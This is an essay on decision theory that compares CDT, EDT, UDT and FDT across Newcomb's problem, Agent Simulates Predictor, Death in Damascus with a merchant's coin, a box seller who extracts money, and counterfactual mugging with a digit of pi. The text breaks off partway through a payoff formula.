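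Hidden-variable theories, of which Bohmian mechanics is the best known, keep a single result for each measurement and add facts that fix it in advance. Aaronson points out that Bohmian mechanics makes the same testable predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so its determinism doesn't help anyone forecast a measurement. He describes it as pushing all the randomness back to the beginning of time. A predictor that can only learn by physical means therefore can't predict a quantum coin toss any better under Bohmian mechanics than if the toss were fundamentally random.

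The physicist Gerard 't Hooft defends a more radical idea, superdeterminism, according to which measurement results are correlated with experimenters' decisions about what to measure because the two share common causes. Aaronson calls this a cosmic conspiracy and compares it to a God who planted fossils to mislead palaeontologists. He objects that such a theory could accommodate any possible observation. If superdeterminism is true but leaves no usable trace, a predictor can't exploit it. But 't Hooft hopes that a successor to quantum mechanics will reveal the underlying workings. A predictor with that theory, the relevant data and enough time could calculate the result of a quantum coin toss as it would a digit of pi, and the two-toss plan would then be worth only $750,250.

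So it matters only whether the predictor has access to whatever determines the result. Aaronson's definition of predictability allows an observer any technology that the laws of physics permit, but excludes gods and demons. Against such an observer, the first row of the table holds under all the usual interpretations of quantum mechanics. The author of a thought experiment can still stipulate an Omega that reads hidden variables directly, in which case Omega can predict even a quantum coin.

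In practice, an agent might reasonably worry about whether the app on her phone uses a quantum device at all. She can't tell by inspecting the bits, because a good pseudo-random program passes the same statistical tests. Aaronson describes a better method, in which two separated devices that cannot communicate play a guessing game. Devices with answers prepared in advance can win at most 75% of the rounds, but devices that share entangled quantum particles can win about 85%. A score well above 75% shows that the devices were not reading from a prepared list, barring faster-than-light signalling or a cosmic conspiracy. The method needs a few random bits to start and produces many more from them.

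### When the agent can out-compute the predictor

So far, the predictor has either been at least as good at calculating as the agent or lost track of her choice. An imaginary questioner in Aaronson's essay hopes that predictors normally lose track, since predicting an agent might take as much computing power as the agent herself uses. That requirement would not protect her from a predictor with somewhat more power. But suppose the predictor has much less power than she does and still forecasts her correctly by reasoning about the kind of agent she is.

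Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed this case in April 2010 under the name "Agent Simulates Predictor". He credited Wei Dai and others with earlier examples based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The LessWrong user cousin_it published it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor can't simulate her, but it knows her decision theory and how much she can compute. The trouble develops as follows:

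1. Before she chooses, the agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast.
2. She now assigns that forecast probability 1. It keeps probability 1 whichever act she supposes she takes, so she no longer regards it as depending on her choice.
3. With the forecast held constant, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both.
4. The predictor knows that she can simulate it and that she will reason in this way. It can work out steps 1 to 3 without running her in detail, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
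5. Her simulation correctly shows an empty box, and she goes home with $1,000.

An agent with less computing power could not have completed the first step. She would have remained uncertain about the forecast, treated it as depending on her decision, and taken one box for $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the more powerful agent gets.

The predictor forecasts the agent's choice correctly. One commenter on the post finds the problem contradictory, because the predictor seems to foresee two-boxing while its forecast stays the same whatever the agent does. If the argument contains a mistake, it is in step 2. The forecast is a fixed mathematical fact about what the agent's own reasoning produces, so when she holds it constant and varies her act, she considers a case in which the predictor is wrong about her.

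The agent could instead resolve to do the opposite of whatever her simulation shows. When a student asked Aaronson about this, he admitted that a predictor would be in trouble if people had copies of its computer, but added that they don't. Drescher's agent does have the equivalent of such a copy, so she could make every forecast wrong. But if the predictor leaves the box empty when it can't settle on a forecast, she will take only that box and get nothing.

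*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a later post by the user orthonormal, makes the problem exact by replacing the agent and Omega with programs that search for mathematical proofs. The post uses two standard sets of axioms: Peano arithmetic (PA), which covers the whole numbers, and set theory (ZFC), which is stronger and can prove that whatever PA proves is true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds a proof. Omega looks for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box if it proves that the agent will one-box.

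In the first case, the agent uses ZFC with a limit on proof length, and Omega uses PA. The agent can quickly prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. It can therefore prove that if it takes one box, Omega will have filled that box and it will get $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. Omega can verify this in PA by tracing the agent's program step by step, so it fills the box. The agent chooses correctly by relying on Omega's reasoning, without first calculating the forecast.

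The second case swaps the axioms. Omega now has ZFC and a limit on proof length, while the agent has PA and can search far enough to reproduce Omega's whole calculation. If the box is full, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the agent can prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000, and finds no proof of anything better. Either way, the agent takes both boxes. Omega has a short proof of this and leaves the box empty.

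*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* extends the two cases to programs that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. The same arguments work there, so the result does not seem to depend on one particular way of limiting the programs.

The two cases suggest that computing power alone does not cause the problem. In the second, the agent can calculate what Omega does but cannot prove that Omega's axioms are reliable. A commenter on orthonormal's post argues that two-boxing may then be correct, because the agent has no assurance that the forecast will be accurate. But the commenter still finds the result worrying, because the agent proves that one-boxing would bring $0 and never proves that it would bring $1,000,000. Such assurance can't simply be given to both sides, because, as a commenter on the 2011 post notes, if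 the agent and the predictor each had an axiom stating that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent.

Other readers find fault with the problem itself. One calls it underspecified because it does not say what a predictor should do when it fails to prove anything, though orthonormal's first case specifies that Omega leaves the box empty. Another would let predictors respond only to an agent's strategy, meaning what she does in each situation, and not to the decision theory that led her to it. The second objection has some merit, because two agents who perform the same act could receive different amounts if one reasons for longer. An agent who simulated the predictor and then took one box anyway might get nothing if the predictor could not follow her reasoning that far.

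Any predictor with limited computing power will find some agents easier to predict than others, so excluding such cases would rule out most predictors that could exist. An agent who hides her choice in a digit of pi that the predictor can't compute gains up to $500 if the predictor bets on her likelier act. But if the predictor treats every calculation it can't finish as a sign of two-boxing, she is left with an empty box, and would have done better to decide by a method simple enough for it to follow.

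## Why would anyone pay for a coin that the predictor cannot foresee?

In Newcomb's problem, a coin that the predictor can't foresee earns a convinced one-boxer at most an extra $500. In a problem about an appointment with Death, such a coin raises the agent's chance of survival from almost zero to one half, yet under CDT she should not pay even a small fee for it.

*Death in Damascus* entered decision theory through Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo by camel, and Death finds him there the next day, as planned. Death works from an appointment book that gives a time and a city. He filled it in long ago, using very reliable predictions of people's movements, and can't change an entry. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where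 he will be at that time.

Suppose the agent now has to choose between the two cities. If she expects to go to Aleppo, she should expect Death to be there, so Damascus looks safer. But as soon as she leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer, which philosophers call decision instability.

### A merchant with a coin

The philosopher Arif Ahmed added a merchant to the story in *Dicing with Death* (2014). For a small fee, the merchant will toss a coin to determine where the agent goes. Death can predict whether she buys the toss, but not how the coin lands. Let survival be worth 10, death 0, and the fee 1.

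| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Buy the coin toss | −1 or 9, average 4 | −1 or 9, average 4 |

Let p be her credence that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10p, staying is worth 10(1 − p), and the coin is worth 4 whatever p is. If p is one half, each city is worth 5, and for any other p, one of them is worth more. The coin therefore never comes first, and wouldn't even if the fee were 0.01.

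Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, explains why this is not unique to Death. In standard decision theory, the value of a random choice is an average of the values of the possible options. That average can't exceed the value of the best option, so the agent may toss a coin when she is indifferent but never has to.

An EDT agent who supposes that she goes to Aleppo concludes that Death is almost certainly there. If he is right 99% of the time, each city is worth 0.1. The coin is still worth 4 after the fee, so she buys it, and she would buy it at any fee below 4.9.

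FDT agrees with EDT here. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a version with an infallible Death in which survival is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. CDT therefore always values at least one city at $500 or more, and the coin at $499. On the paper's account, Death has in effect run a copy of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure's output were "Aleppo", the copy's output would have been the same and Death would be in Aleppo. If the output were "buy the coin", Death would have foreseen the purchase, but he couldn't have learned from the copy how the coin would land. With the payoffs in the table, FDT therefore values each city at 0 and the coin at 4.

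Now suppose that the merchant's coin is really a pseudo-random program whose output Death can compute. He foresees that she will buy the toss and where it will send her, so she pays the fee and dies, for a total of −1. Under both EDT and FDT, she should now decline the toss, because she can go to either city for free.

CDT advises against buying either coin, but the value it assigns to the computable one depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure that she won't buy it, Death's location gives her no evidence about the program's output, and CDT values the toss at 4, the same as a quantum toss. If she is sure that she will buy it, CDT values the toss at −1.

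She may not know which kind of coin the merchant has. If r is the probability that Death can't foresee how it lands, the toss is worth 5r − 1 under EDT and FDT against an infallible Death, so she should buy whenever r is above 0.2. This threshold is low because she will die anyway without the coin, so she has almost nothing to lose. In Newcomb's problem she had to be almost certain that the predictor couldn't calculate her digits of pi, because she could lose a million dollars.

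### Following the deliberation to its end

Defenders of CDT object that the calculation stops too early. When the agent notices that she is leaning towards Damascus, she gets evidence about where Death is. James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, who build on Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, say she should update on this evidence and recalculate until her credences stop changing.

Soares and Levinstein work through an example in which fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and survival is again worth $1,000. The agent begins 90% sure that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so she becomes more inclined to flee, which makes Aleppo look more dangerous. The process ends when she is 50.05% sure that she will stay, because both options are then worth $499.50.

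In Ahmed's problem, travelling is free, so the agent ends up evenly divided between the cities. In *On Dicing with Death*, a defence of CDT, Lu (2018) proves that the merchant's coin has probability zero in this equilibrium. Deliberation therefore leads back to values of 5 for each city and 4 for the coin, and the agent still refuses the coin.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses a survival value of 10, a penalty of 1 for fleeing and a Death who is right 99% of the time. She reports an equilibrium in which the agent flees with probability 0.474, but her payoffs give about 0.449. The reported figure would be right if the penalty were 0.5. The error doesn't affect her main result, which concerns an attempt to reconcile EDT with CDT by letting an EDT agent learn about her own inclinations as she deliberates. Such an agent always ends up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.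 In Death in Damascus, the agent's choice depends on exactly how her evidence about Death changes during deliberation, so the two theories can still disagree.

The equilibrium theorists also disagree about what she should do once she is evenly divided. Joyce permits her to pick either city, while Arntzenius thinks CDT only tells her what to believe at that point. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues against Arntzenius that an agent can rationally choose an act she knows she will regret. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's approach miscalculates expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively sides with Joyce.

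In equilibrium, CDT can recommend a bet that is sure to lose. In Arbital's online reference entry *Death in Damascus*, the agent is offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if she survives. She thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so CDT values the ticket at $5.50 whichever city she picks, and she buys it. Against an infallible Death, the ticket never pays. Her 50% is a reasonable credence about where Death is but a bad estimate of her chance of surviving, which she knows is zero.

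### A free coin in the agent's head

An evenly divided agent still ends up in one city, so something must break the tie. William Harper concluded in 1986 that such an agent has turned herself into a chance device. If so, Lu asks why she would pay for randomness that she can have for free. She could also toss the penny herself instead of handing it to the merchant. A free coin that Death can't foresee is worth 5, so CDT would be right to turn down the merchant's coin, which is worth 4.

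The outcome then depends on whether Death can predict how she breaks the tie. In a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz separates four cases. With a fee of 1, the average payoffs are as follows.

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent, who stays undecided | EDT agent, who makes up her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the merchant's coin | 5 | 4 |
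| Only the merchant's coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in the first two rows, and Schwarz counts both as counterexamples to EDT. But they depend on the assumption that only the CDT agent can remain undecided. If the EDT agent could also remain undecided, that option would be worth 5 to her too, and she would take it.

The third row is Ahmed's case. Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision there. An undecided agent can be certain that Death has foreseen how she will break the tie, which makes her state of indecision worth 0. CDT still values each city at 5 and the coin at 4, so she has reason to leave that state. But if she becomes certain that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better by the amount of the fee. So no choice or state of indecision is stable.

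Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but he doesn't think it shows that buying the coin is rational. He asks us to imagine that the price is the agent's arms. If she is sure she will pay it, she should think that going straight to Aleppo would give her the same even chance of survival with her arms intact. He suggests that decision theory might give no verdict here, or that CDT might need an extra rule to rank unstable states by how well the agent expects to do in them. By that measure, deciding to buy the coin is best. The extra rule would give CDT the verdict Ahmed wants, but only by evaluating a decision by what the agent should expect given that she makes it, which is very close to what EDT does.

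Lu argues instead that the third row makes no sense until someone explains how Death predicts the agent's choice. Death might extrapolate from her past behaviour, but she has never faced this choice before, and meeting Death would surely disrupt her habits. He might also simulate her reasoning, but Lu argues that even a perfect simulation would only reach the point where she is evenly divided, because what she does after that seems random even to her.

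This reply confuses two kinds of uncertainty. A tie-break can be unpredictable to the agent without being physically random. Soares and Levinstein describe the mental coin in their example as pseudo-random, because the agent can find no pattern in it but Death knows how it will land. If she always breaks ties alphabetically, or if some detail of her brain breaks them, a simulation that includes that rule or detail will give the same result. Lu's objection does succeed if Death copies only her reasoning and omits whatever breaks ties. It would also succeed if quantum events in her brain broke them.

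Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the penalties he faces. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her muscles and face right up to the kick, so using the gadget deprives him of information, and CDT recommends it. In the second, he makes up his mind when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her in this case, and that people want to buy the merchant's coin because they mistake the second kind of case for the first.

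But the second goalkeeper still saves 99% of shots. If that record applies to kickers like her who choose a side themselves, she will score about 1% of the time without the gadget and about half the time with it. Lu's verdict is attractive mainly because it is hard to believe that anyone could keep up such a record with his eyes closed. Lu accepts that CDT agents would do badly if Death had this power and they had no free way to randomise, but blames the situation rather than the theory, as defenders of two-boxing do in Newcomb's problem.

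### Two boxes for a dollar each

That defence is harder to maintain when the agent could walk away. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

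Whichever box he buys, it contains the money only if the seller predicted his choice incorrectly. He therefore actually loses 25 cents on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25).

Under CDT, the buyer uses his credences about a prediction he can no longer affect. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences that she predicted he would buy the first box, the second box and neither box, respectively. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. Buying that box seems to have an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it. Under EDT and FDT, he keeps his dollar.

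Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier offer. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A CDT buyer who can't bind himself in advance knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, though he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The seller doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, a CDT agent values one of them at $1.05 or more, though it is really worth 94.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

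The argument works only if the seller can foresee the output of any random device the buyer has. Suppose he lets a quantum coin choose the box. The seller has filled at least one of the boxes, because she can't have predicted that he would buy both. The coin therefore selects a full box at least half the time, and on average he actually gains the 50 cents that CDT led him to expect.

| How the buyer picks a box | His average result |
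|---|---|
| He decides, and the seller is right 75% of the time | −$0.25 |
| He tosses a coin that she can't foresee | At least +$0.50 |
| He uses a pseudo-random program that she can run | −$1.00 |
| He tosses an unforeseeable coin, but she leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to randomise | −$1.00 |

A CDT buyer who has such a coin may not use it. As in Zollman's general argument, CDT never ranks the toss above the better box, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically can follow CDT and still lose. Adding one cent to the first box might also end his indifference.

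The seller may well foresee that the buyer will toss a coin, even though she can't foresee how it lands. She can then leave both boxes empty, as in the last row. A CDT buyer who suspects this may decline to buy and so avoid the loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore prefer a seller who watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes a loss, so CDT rules it out, and the buyer chooses a box without the coin and loses money as before.

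In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies much as he did to Ahmed. He says the buyer should stay undecided, and will make a profit if the seller can't foresee how he will break the tie. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. In another post, Schwarz complains that nobody has ever defended what critics call orthodox CDT, in which an agent acts on the credences she had before deliberating. But Joyce's version of CDT is also vulnerable, because it lets an evenly divided buyer pick either box, and he loses 25 cents on average if the seller predicts his pick correctly 75% of the time.

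Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that unpredictability should be a condition for following CDT. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly however it reasons. Defenders of CDT who require unpredictability would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

They also consider a repair that keeps two-boxing. The buyer could use a range of credences instead of a single one, and judge each option by its worst expected value in that range. If the range is wide enough, each box might well be empty, so he declines both. The same rule would make Ahmed's agent buy the merchant's coin, because each city is worth 0 in the worst case and the coin is always worth 4.

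According to Zollman, a drawback of this rule is that the agent regards herself as worse off once she learns how the coin landed. If the coin sends her to Aleppo, going there is again worth 0 in the worst case, while another toss is worth 4. Unless something binds her to the first result, she will pay the merchant a second time, and then a third.

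## Should you pay in a counterfactual mugging if the coin is a digit of pi?

In the problems about Death and the box seller, the agent could use a coin to hide her choice from a predictor. In counterfactual mugging, the coin is part of the problem's setup. The agent doesn't toss it, and it has already landed against her by the time she hears of it.

Vladimir Nesov described the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails. Omega never lies, and it can work out what she would have done. She knew nothing of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

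Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

A policy of refusing to pay is worth $0, because no money changes hands however the coin lands. If the agent had known about the game in advance, she would have gained by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused. But she had no such opportunity, and now she can only lose $100 or nothing.

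A CDT or EDT agent refuses, because paying can't cause her to receive the $10,000 and is no evidence that she will. A UDT agent pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. The output of an FDT agent's procedure also determines what Omega would have predicted on heads, so she pays if she still gives heads some weight after hearing the result, and otherwise refuses.

### The dispute over a physical coin

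The argument for refusing is that the agent gets nothing for the $100. The argument for paying starts from the kind of person the agent should want to be. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines Omega telling her that it would have given her $10,000, but it simulated her and the simulation refused to pay. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. If this visit is as likely as one in which Omega asks her for $100, she should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when Omega asks.

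Someone who refuses can reply that the two visits are no longer equally likely. The coin has landed, and the $4,950 average includes a case she knows did not happen, so an appeal to the average won't persuade her. The defender of paying can answer that a decision theory should also give good advice before the coin lands, and that a theory is flawed if its followers would buy a contract to stop themselves from obeying it later. This is a real objection to refusing, but it doesn't show that someone who never had the chance to sign should act as if she had. Nesov changed his mind more than once about what a human should do, and ended up unsure about people but trusting the theory that says to pay.

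Another commenter compares the problem to a lottery. A company selling $100 tickets comes to the agent's house with its last two, one of which must win $10,000. She is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one for her, and it loses. Two people who replied thought that she owed Bob the $100, although the ticket was by then worthless. However, Bob is a friend, and she may want to keep his goodwill and have him take similar chances for her again. He might also have given her the prize from a winning ticket even if she would never have repaid him for a losing one. People will therefore pay for a fair gamble after losing it, but they may do so for reasons that don't apply to Omega.

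A different objection introduces No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before the box is opened, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (The commenter who first did this sum got 0.31, by entering the $100 as $1,000.)

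Other commenters answer that Omega is standing in front of the agent, and that she has no reason to believe in No-mega. A UDT agent can't dismiss No-mega as easily, because she judges policies by the probabilities she had before Omega appeared. If she thought at that point that No-mega was at least half as likely as Omega, she should refuse.

### Does it matter if the other branch is real?

Under the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin would land heads in half the branches, and a real person in those branches would receive the $10,000. Nesov excludes this case in a postscript by asking readers to assume that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in nearly all branches.

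Without that assumption, an agent who cares about her counterparts in other branches as much as about herself has a further reason to pay, because her paying is evidence that Omega predicted it in the heads branches too. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT still doesn't, because handing over money in one branch has no effect on a prediction in another. If she cares only about her own branch, both theories recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying in either case, and the policy is still worth $4,950, because the heads and tails branches have the same weights that the two sides of the coin had before.

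So whether the other branch is real matters only to some agents. An agent who would pay only to benefit real people in another branch has no reason to pay when the coin is a digit of pi, because the digit is the same in every branch and there are no such people.

### A digit in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin toss with the parity of a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent it has just found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and asks her for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid on an even digit. If she considered even and odd equally likely beforehand, the expected value of a policy of paying was again $4,950.

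The obvious reason for treating the two problems differently is that a coin could have landed either way and a digit of pi could not have been different. Nesov thinks this intuition is mistaken. Chris Leong (2020), in *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, points out that the coin couldn't have landed differently in a deterministic universe either. The one difference he accepts is that only the coin's other result is consistent with everything the agent knows.

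It is harder to say how Omega could make its prediction. The next digit, for example, is a 5, so the agent stands to receive $10,000. Omega has to work out what she would do if it were even. An ordinary prediction of her behaviour can't include her discovering that the digit is even, because it is odd.

Nesov's solution is to treat the agent as a program, one part of which calculates the digit and checks whether it is odd. Omega copies the program, replaces that check with the answer "even", and runs the copy to see whether it pays. Suppose the program pays only if the digit is odd. The unedited program would calculate a 5 and pay, but the edited copy keeps its money, so the agent gets nothing.

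Omega can make this edit without contradiction. If it replaces a call to the pi routine with the number 7, the result is an ordinary program that runs, though it differs from the original. Nesov adds that anyone who imagines a coin landing the other way does much the same thing, replacing the agent's record of "heads" with "tails".

The result of a physical coin toss may be a single entry in the agent's memory, which is easy to find and change. Her knowledge of a digit of pi could instead be spread through tangled machine code in which no single step is labelled as the parity check. According to Nesov, Omega can tell from the wording of the problem that it should look for whatever the agent uses to answer the question about the digit.

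### Being told the digit and calculating it

Wei Dai pointed out in the comments that Omega doesn't need to edit anything if the agent only hears the parity from Omega. Omega can find out what her program does when told "the digit is even" by running it with that message as input. This works even if the message is false, because the program will still respond to it in a definite way.

Leong uses the same idea for Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a stranded man only if he predicts the man will pay him once they reach town. A perfect predictor would never bring a man who doesn't pay to town, so it is unclear what it means to predict how such a man would behave there. Leong asks instead what the man would do if he received the sights and sounds of being in town.

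This works only if the agent takes the message at face value. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers an agent who verifies the digit for herself. If the digit is odd, there is no answer to what she would have done after verifying that it was even, because verifying would have shown it was odd. One could ask what she would do if her verification malfunctioned, but then she has to doubt her own faculties.

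For an agent who calculates the digit, the payoff depends on Omega's method. Wei Dai had argued, in the exchange with Nesov that led to the follow-up post, that such an agent should refuse if she finds that the digit has gone against her. He assumed that Omega would predict her by simulating her as she is. He gave no figures, but Nesov's payoffs supply them:

- If the digit is odd, the simulated agent also calculates that it is odd. She pays in the simulation, and Omega gives the real agent $10,000.
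- If the digit is even, she calculates that it is even and refuses, at no cost.

Her policy of calculating the digit and paying only if it is odd is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000. This is $50 more than always paying, because half the time it saves her $100.

Nesov replied that Omega would instead edit her calculation so that it gives an even digit, then compute what she does. The edited copy refuses to pay, so she gets nothing when the digit is odd. She also refuses when it is even, so her policy is worth $0.

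| The agent's policy | Omega tells its simulation "even", and she trusts the message | Omega runs her program unaltered, and she calculates | Omega edits her calculation to give "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit seems odd | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When Omega runs the agent's program unaltered, refusing to pay on an even digit is consistent with UDT. The refusal loses the agent nothing in the odd case, because Omega's prediction there depends on what she does after calculating an odd digit. This removes the conflict that made the problem interesting. Nesov could fairly object that this is a different problem, because Omega does not check what it claims to check. But "Omega predicts what you would have done" does not fully describe the problem unless Omega's method is also specified.

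An agent who doesn't know the method should strongly favor paying. If e is the probability that Omega edits, paying only on an odd digit is worth $5,000(1 − e), which is less than the $4,950 from always paying when e exceeds 1%.

Wei Dai also found a reason to pay an Omega that edits, and it doesn't require supposing that the digit might have been different. When the agent's check returns "even", she can't tell whether the digit really is even or she is an edited copy in a world where it is odd. If each is equally likely, paying has a 50% chance of costing her $100 and a 50% chance of earning the original agent $10,000. Under CDT, too, she should pay if she values the original's money as much as her own, just as Neal's agent had a causal reason to take one box when she might be a simulation.

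Nesov later replied that he no longer wanted to separate logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the output of one's own program, because the agent can know her source code and still be uncertain about what it will do. Wei Dai's version has the advantage of needing no logical counterfactual, but it applies only if Omega actually runs an edited copy that reasons as she does.

### What would you do if 0 were odd?

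Wei Dai begins his main objection by asking Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, then with the smallest non-negative integer, and finally with 0. If Nesov would stop paying at some point, Dai asks what is special about the digit of pi. If Nesov would pay even for 0, Dai asks how Omega works out what he would do if 0 were odd.

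On further thought, Wei Dai concluded that such questions have no objective answer, whether about 0 or about the digit. Omega's answer depends on the details of its program and is more or less arbitrary. An agent who knew those details and expected a large enough reward would rewrite her own program so that Omega computed the answer she wanted. A decision algorithm is reflectively consistent if it never has reason to replace itself, and Wei Dai inferred that no algorithm could meet this condition if it had to handle every problem of this sort.

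Nesov replies that the cases differ in degree. A message from Omega enters the agent's program at one identifiable point. Her knowledge of the 10,000th digit is a little harder to isolate, but it comes from a single procedure and is independent of most other things she knows. The evenness of small numbers affects nearly everything she does, so changing it would take extensive and unintuitive surgery. He thinks this is still possible in principle, but concedes that much depends on how Omega understands the question.

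In another exchange below the post, a commenter asks what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone doing decimal long multiplication would write down the 8, multiply the 1 by 3, and get 38. In binary, the calculation never uses the product 3 × 3, so the answer would still be 39. Nesov replies, "Which 3*3?" He means that the supposition makes sense only as a change to a particular part of a particular system.

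This answer keeps the question meaningful but concedes much of Wei Dai's point. Two agents who always behave alike could calculate the digit in different ways, so the same edit could make one pay and leave the other unaffected. An agent who checks the digit with a second program might see the results disagree and realise that somebody had tampered with her. Omega's prediction would then depend on how her program is designed as well as on her policy. The problem has a definite answer if it specifies exactly what Omega edits, but it is hard to see why that edit, rather than some other, should determine what she would have done.

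The wider literature is similarly divided. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic are violated when one supposes a contradiction and how this affects other statements, but they are not sure these questions are meaningful. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although this may well be contradictory. They add that an FDT agent only has to ask how a prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output.

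Neither observation helps much here. Mathematicians don't yet know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, but an agent who has calculated the digit knows that it is even. Omega also has to suppose that pi is different, not just that the agent's output is.

### Preferring the shorter proof

The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* produced a more principled method, which compares the lengths of proofs. A reader asked why the problem was hard, since Omega could inspect the part of the agent's program that finds the digit separately from the part that decides whether to pay. This question gave the post's author the idea.

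Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd, and Omega wants to know whether the agent would pay if it were even. A false statement implies everything, so "if the digit is even, she pays" and "if the digit is even, she refuses" are both provable. But if she is disposed to pay, the proofs are very different:

1. To prove that she pays, Omega supposes that the digit is even. Her check must then report "even", and the next step in her program is to pay.
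2. To prove that she refuses, Omega has to calculate the digit, find that it is odd, derive a contradiction from the supposition, and conclude from the contradiction that she refuses.

Omega predicts that she would pay because the proof that she pays is much shorter than the proof that she doesn't. Programs that search for proofs about their own possible actions already use the same rule of relying on the shorter proof.

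The rule usually gives only one answer if the digit is hard to calculate. If there were short proofs both that the agent pays and that she refuses, Omega could combine them into a short proof that the digit is not even. The supposition also applies to every correct calculation of the digit, so checking it with a second program would not reveal any tampering. However, Omega needs a short proof that the agent's program calculates pi. If her code is too complicated for that, a proof that goes through the contradiction may be shorter than the direct one.

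*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a graded version for statements of the form "if the agent does this, she gets that much". It calls some of these counterfactuals natural and others spurious. A spurious counterfactual has a proof that first simulates the agent and then uses the fact that she did not take the act. Each competing statement gets a weight that falls with the length of its proof. If the weight halves with every extra symbol, a statement with a proof ten symbols shorter than its only competitor's gets 1,024 times as much weight, or 99.9% of the total.

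A commenter on the 2012 post doubts that proof length is the right standard. The parity of some digit might have a very short proof, shorter than any proof of how the agent behaves, and it seems unfair to penalise her for that. The post's author replies that a logical coin may need to be harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. If the coin were a statement as obvious as "1 is not equal to 1", even an agent who could bind herself in advance would see the result at once and decline the bargain.

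This is a reasonable reply to Wei Dai's series of substitutions. It distinguishes a digit of pi, which can serve as a coin for an agent who could once have been unsure of it, from 0, which can't. But the line between them is blurred and moves with the length of the agent's program, and it is odd for $10,000 to depend on that length. The reply also doesn't address what happens when an agent who could not calculate the digit writes a successor program that can.

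### Who picked the digit?

One commenter on Nesov's follow-up objects that Omega could have looked up the digit first, which would let it reliably take money from people who pay. Nesov replies by stipulating that Omega is not trying to win and that its decision to run the game does not depend on the digit.

An agent who meets Omega may not be sure of that. Suppose she gives probability s to the hypothesis that Omega picks only digits it knows to be even, and otherwise thinks its choice is fair. A policy of paying is then worth

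−$100s + $4,950(1 − s),

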